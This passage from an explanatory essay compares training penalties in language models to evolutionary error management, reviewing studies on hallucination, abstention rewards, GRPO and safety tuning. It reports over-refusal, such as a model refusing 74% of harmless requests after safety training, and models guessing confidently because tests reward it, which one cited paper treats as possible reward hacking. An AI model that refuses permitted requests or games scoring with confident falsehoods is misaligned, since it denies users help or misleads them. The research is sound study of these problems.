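When the models answered directly, stating how bad each error would be also shifted their probability estimates by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same. McKay and Efferson's distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief applies here, because a coherent model would change only its decision, not its probability estimate. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models gave danger a higher probability when a miss was worse.

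The models rarely detected a missing cost. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the cases and asked the models what information was missing. Models that answered directly were right in only 11% to 43% of all cases. If a developer forgets to state a cost, a small model will probably make a decision anyway.

### Why a leaning doesn't reveal its cause

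Released models often lean strongly toward one kind of error, but the direction varies across tasks, and instructions can reverse it. Even trivial details of a prompt can shift the leaning. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. For a model with a d′ of 1.9 and no leaning, an increase of that size in c would lower the hit rate from 83% to 57% and the false alarm rate from 17% to 4%.

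A leaning that stayed the same would still have several possible explanations. A judge that accepts too much faulty work may have learned that unfair criticism is the worse error, perhaps because people who rated its answers in training disliked it. It may expect most work to be sound, which would justify requiring stronger evidence before rejecting any. It may also prefer the word "yes", or trust authors who say they have finished. Any of these four causes could produce the same errors. Asking the judge for a probability helps to separate the first two, but less so if the probability changes when the costs do.

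Comparing releases of a model doesn't show what causes a leaning either, because they usually differ in data, training methods and intended use all at once. *Represented but misread* compares models before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. When a prompt stated how common each answer was, the models without post-training adjusted too little, while the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted too much. Post-training therefore seems to affect how models use base rates, but it changes many things besides the penalty for each error. Testing whether that penalty creates a leaning requires varying it while keeping the model, the data and the prompt the same.

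## Experiments that change the cost of an error during training

The closest test of the evolutionary analogy is to train copies of one model with different penalties for an error and compare whether they tend toward false alarms or misses. Most such experiments use questions with known answers instead of threats. The model can either answer or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" is like raising an alarm, so a wrong answer corresponds to a miss and an unnecessary "I don't know" to a false alarm.

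### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models confidently state falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

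They propose adding a penalty and stating it in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, and the model's answer has probability q of being correct. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. This is the threshold rule for alarms again. Withholding a correct answer loses 1 point and giving a wrong one loses 3, so the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

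OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last three rows apply different penalties to the paper's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 22% | 24% |
| **Wrong** | 26% | 75% |
| **No answer** | 52% | 1% |
| **Average score, no penalty** | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| **Average score, penalty of 1** | −0.04 | −0.51 |
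| **Average score, penalty of 3** | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 or more per wrong answer, both models would score higher by never answering.

The comparison doesn't show that a penalty caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues' argument is also indirect, since a test score is not itself a training reward. They argue that developers end up selecting for guessing because they choose data, methods and models by their test scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically.

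The version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* published in *Nature* adds an experiment on how scoring instructions affect abstention. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered. When the prompt told it to make its best guess because errors carried no penalty, it left only 1.5% unanswered. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its accuracy on the questions it had already answered stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones. A single instruction therefore stopped the model from abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong.

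Stated penalties work less well at getting models to abstain. Four leading models in the *Nature* paper abstained more when abstaining earned more credit, but at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, they would still have scored better by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 on tests of maths, medicine and science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely in Yamin and colleagues' emergency medicine cases.

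### Rewards for admitting ignorance

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining varied. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

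| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| **−1** | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| **−0.5** | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| **0** | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| **+0.5** | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the reward made the model more cautious. The last step replaced answers with abstentions on about 10% of the questions, and roughly 63% of those answers would have been correct. That fits the rule, under which the model should drop answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being correct. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because only about 13% of the dropped answers would have been correct, whereas the rule implies 25% to 50%.

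Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest "truthfulness", which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure uses the same values they trained that model on. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher (0.515 against 0.492). The best reward depends on the purpose, as does the best alarm threshold.

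Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer, with abstention fixed at 0. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard maths problems:

| Penalty | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| **1** | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| **10** | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removes about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 loses about seven correct answers for each wrong one removed, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as losing a correct one.

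They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. With no penalty for wrong answers, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether. This was a failure of training, because a model that never answers scores 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even under the penalty of 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly failed in the same way. Partway through training it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to 10%.

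A user can also undo some of the model's caution by repeating a question. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers also rose, to as much as 7%.

### When the penalty gets lost in training

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to train one model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt. In Mohamadi and colleagues' attempt, the abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points as the penalty rose from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why another group's earlier attempt failed completely.

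The earlier attempt used GRPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four correct answers and four wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. The larger penalty therefore has no effect on the update.

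After the adjustment, the size of the penalty affects training only when a single group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found few such groups. Wei and colleagues used the same adjustment, so the differences between the last three rows of their table must come from such groups or from chance.

He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and kept very large penalties from dominating training. They then asked a 4-billion-parameter model for different levels of accuracy. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to adjust to a stated accuracy target, although this one fell about 9 points short of the 90% target.

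### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can also train a model to report how likely its answer is to be correct, and choose a threshold later. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. With stated confidence s, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one earns −s².

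This reward is highest on average when the model states its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by claiming certainty. The average reward for an honest report is the square of the probability of being right, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

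| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| **Reward for correctness only** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| **Reward for correctness and confidence** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the error in stated confidence on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. On other subjects, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, which is too much for a threshold of 1%, or even 10%, to work as a developer intends.

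In principle, a developer with accurate confidence scores can set a threshold on them and doesn't need to train the model to favour one kind of error. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths problems, models trained with a penalty did better than a threshold on stated confidence whenever wrong answers were penalised. Stated confidence may not yet be accurate enough for the threshold, the simpler approach, to do better.

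### The amount of safety training

Safety training uses examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a few hundred such examples made models considerably safer, but that too many led them to refuse harmless requests.

In an extreme case, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe responses on a broader set of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark rose from 2% to 74%. Although the training examples were about politics, the model became more cautious on other topics too. If every response that wasn't unsafe counts as a hit, d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.3 and c from +0.7 to −1.8. These values are rough because the two rates come from different sets of requests, but nearly all of the change is in the threshold.

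Adding harmless examples to the training data makes a model less likely to refuse requests. *STAR-1* (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests and then added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled them. On average, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. If one in 100 requests of this kind is harmful, adding the harmless examples is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

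The choice of harmless examples matters as well as their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary harmless instructions still over-refused heavily, while training on harmless requests with the same triggers as the harmful ones gave a better balance. Karne's monitor improved similarly when its training included indirectly worded harmless prompts. Such examples help the model learn what makes a request harmful, so they can improve sensitivity as well as move the threshold.

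The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. At every number tested, models trained only on rationales refused fewer harmless requests than models whose training included refusal statements. *DataRx* (2026) found that safer models generally over-refused more. It also found that increasing the share of safety examples from one dataset sometimes made attacks succeed more often, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm.

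These studies are weaker tests of the analogy than the experiments with rewards. Adding harmful examples makes errors on them count for more, but it also makes harmful requests seem more common and teaches the model which words tend to go with them. If the model then refuses more, any of these could be the reason, which isn't a problem when only the penalty changes.

### Training compared with natural selection

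The reward experiments support the central claim of the analogy. Models trained with heavier penalties for wrong answers tend to be more cautious, and this tendency persists when the penalties change, as Johnson and colleagues say evolved biases do. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, trained without a penalty for errors, averaged 0.84 points when scored the same way but −2.36 when 20 points were deducted for each error.

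Like selection, which works in small steps, training can get stuck before reaching the best solution. This happened with the model that stopped answering under a penalty of 20.

The main difference from evolution is that a training penalty is someone's estimate of harm, or just a convenient way to mark a test. Overlooking a snake reduces an animal's number of descendants whether or not anyone has judged how bad the error is. A test that gives zero points both to a false statement about a medicine and to "I don't know" treats them as equally harmful, though nobody decided that they are. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A model can therefore be well adapted to its training and still make the more harmful kind of error too often in use.

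GRPO training also differs from natural selection because the algorithm can discard the size of a penalty, even when the developer chose it correctly. In natural selection, an error has a larger effect if it reduces an animal's number of offspring by more.

Developers can adjust a model faster than evolution can adjust a species, because they can change a reward and retrain, or sometimes just change the prompt. But later training can also remove a tendency that nobody meant to change. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained seven chat models further on ordinary instruction data. With one common dataset, refusals of harmful requests weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with those requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points.

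### Distorted probabilities or different actions

McKay and Efferson's distinction between biased belief and biased behaviour affects how a developer can correct a bias caused by a training penalty. If the penalty affects only the model's choice to answer or refuse, the developer can correct the bias with an instruction or a new threshold. If it distorts the model's probabilities, the developer also has to recalibrate them.

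Some evidence suggests that the models' actions change more than the information underlying them. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining after one instruction, although its knowledge was the same. In the models that had become more willing to help with harmful requests, a simple classifier could still identify those requests from the models' activations.

Damani and colleagues' results are more mixed. After the model was trained only for correctness, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.50. The average probability it assigned to the words of its answer did much better, at 0.72. The model therefore still had some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. But those word probabilities were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, so the inaccuracy wasn't limited to the stated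 confidence.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that confident falsehoods and inappropriate refusals are both forms of miscalibration. This may describe the behaviour correctly, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model that refuses too much may overestimate danger, or it may estimate danger correctly but refuse when the probability of harm is too low to justify refusing.

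Finding harmfulness in a model's activations doesn't show whether training changed the model's estimates of harm. A classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly even if training has doubled the odds of harm that the model assigns to every request.

A better experiment would start with one model and train several copies that differ only in the penalty for a wrong answer, using an algorithm that preserves the size of the penalty. The researchers would then ask every copy the same new questions and reward each for accurate probabilities under the same scoring rule. Every copy would have to judge the same proposed answers, because a cautious copy might otherwise choose different ones. If the copies gave the same probabilities but abstained at different levels of confidence, the penalty would have changed only their actions. If copies with heavier penalties also gave lower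 probabilities that the same answers were right, the penalty would have distorted their beliefs too. Rewarding the copies under the scoring rule would involve further training, which might repair a distortion before anyone measured it, so the researchers should also compare the copies' word probabilities before that step.
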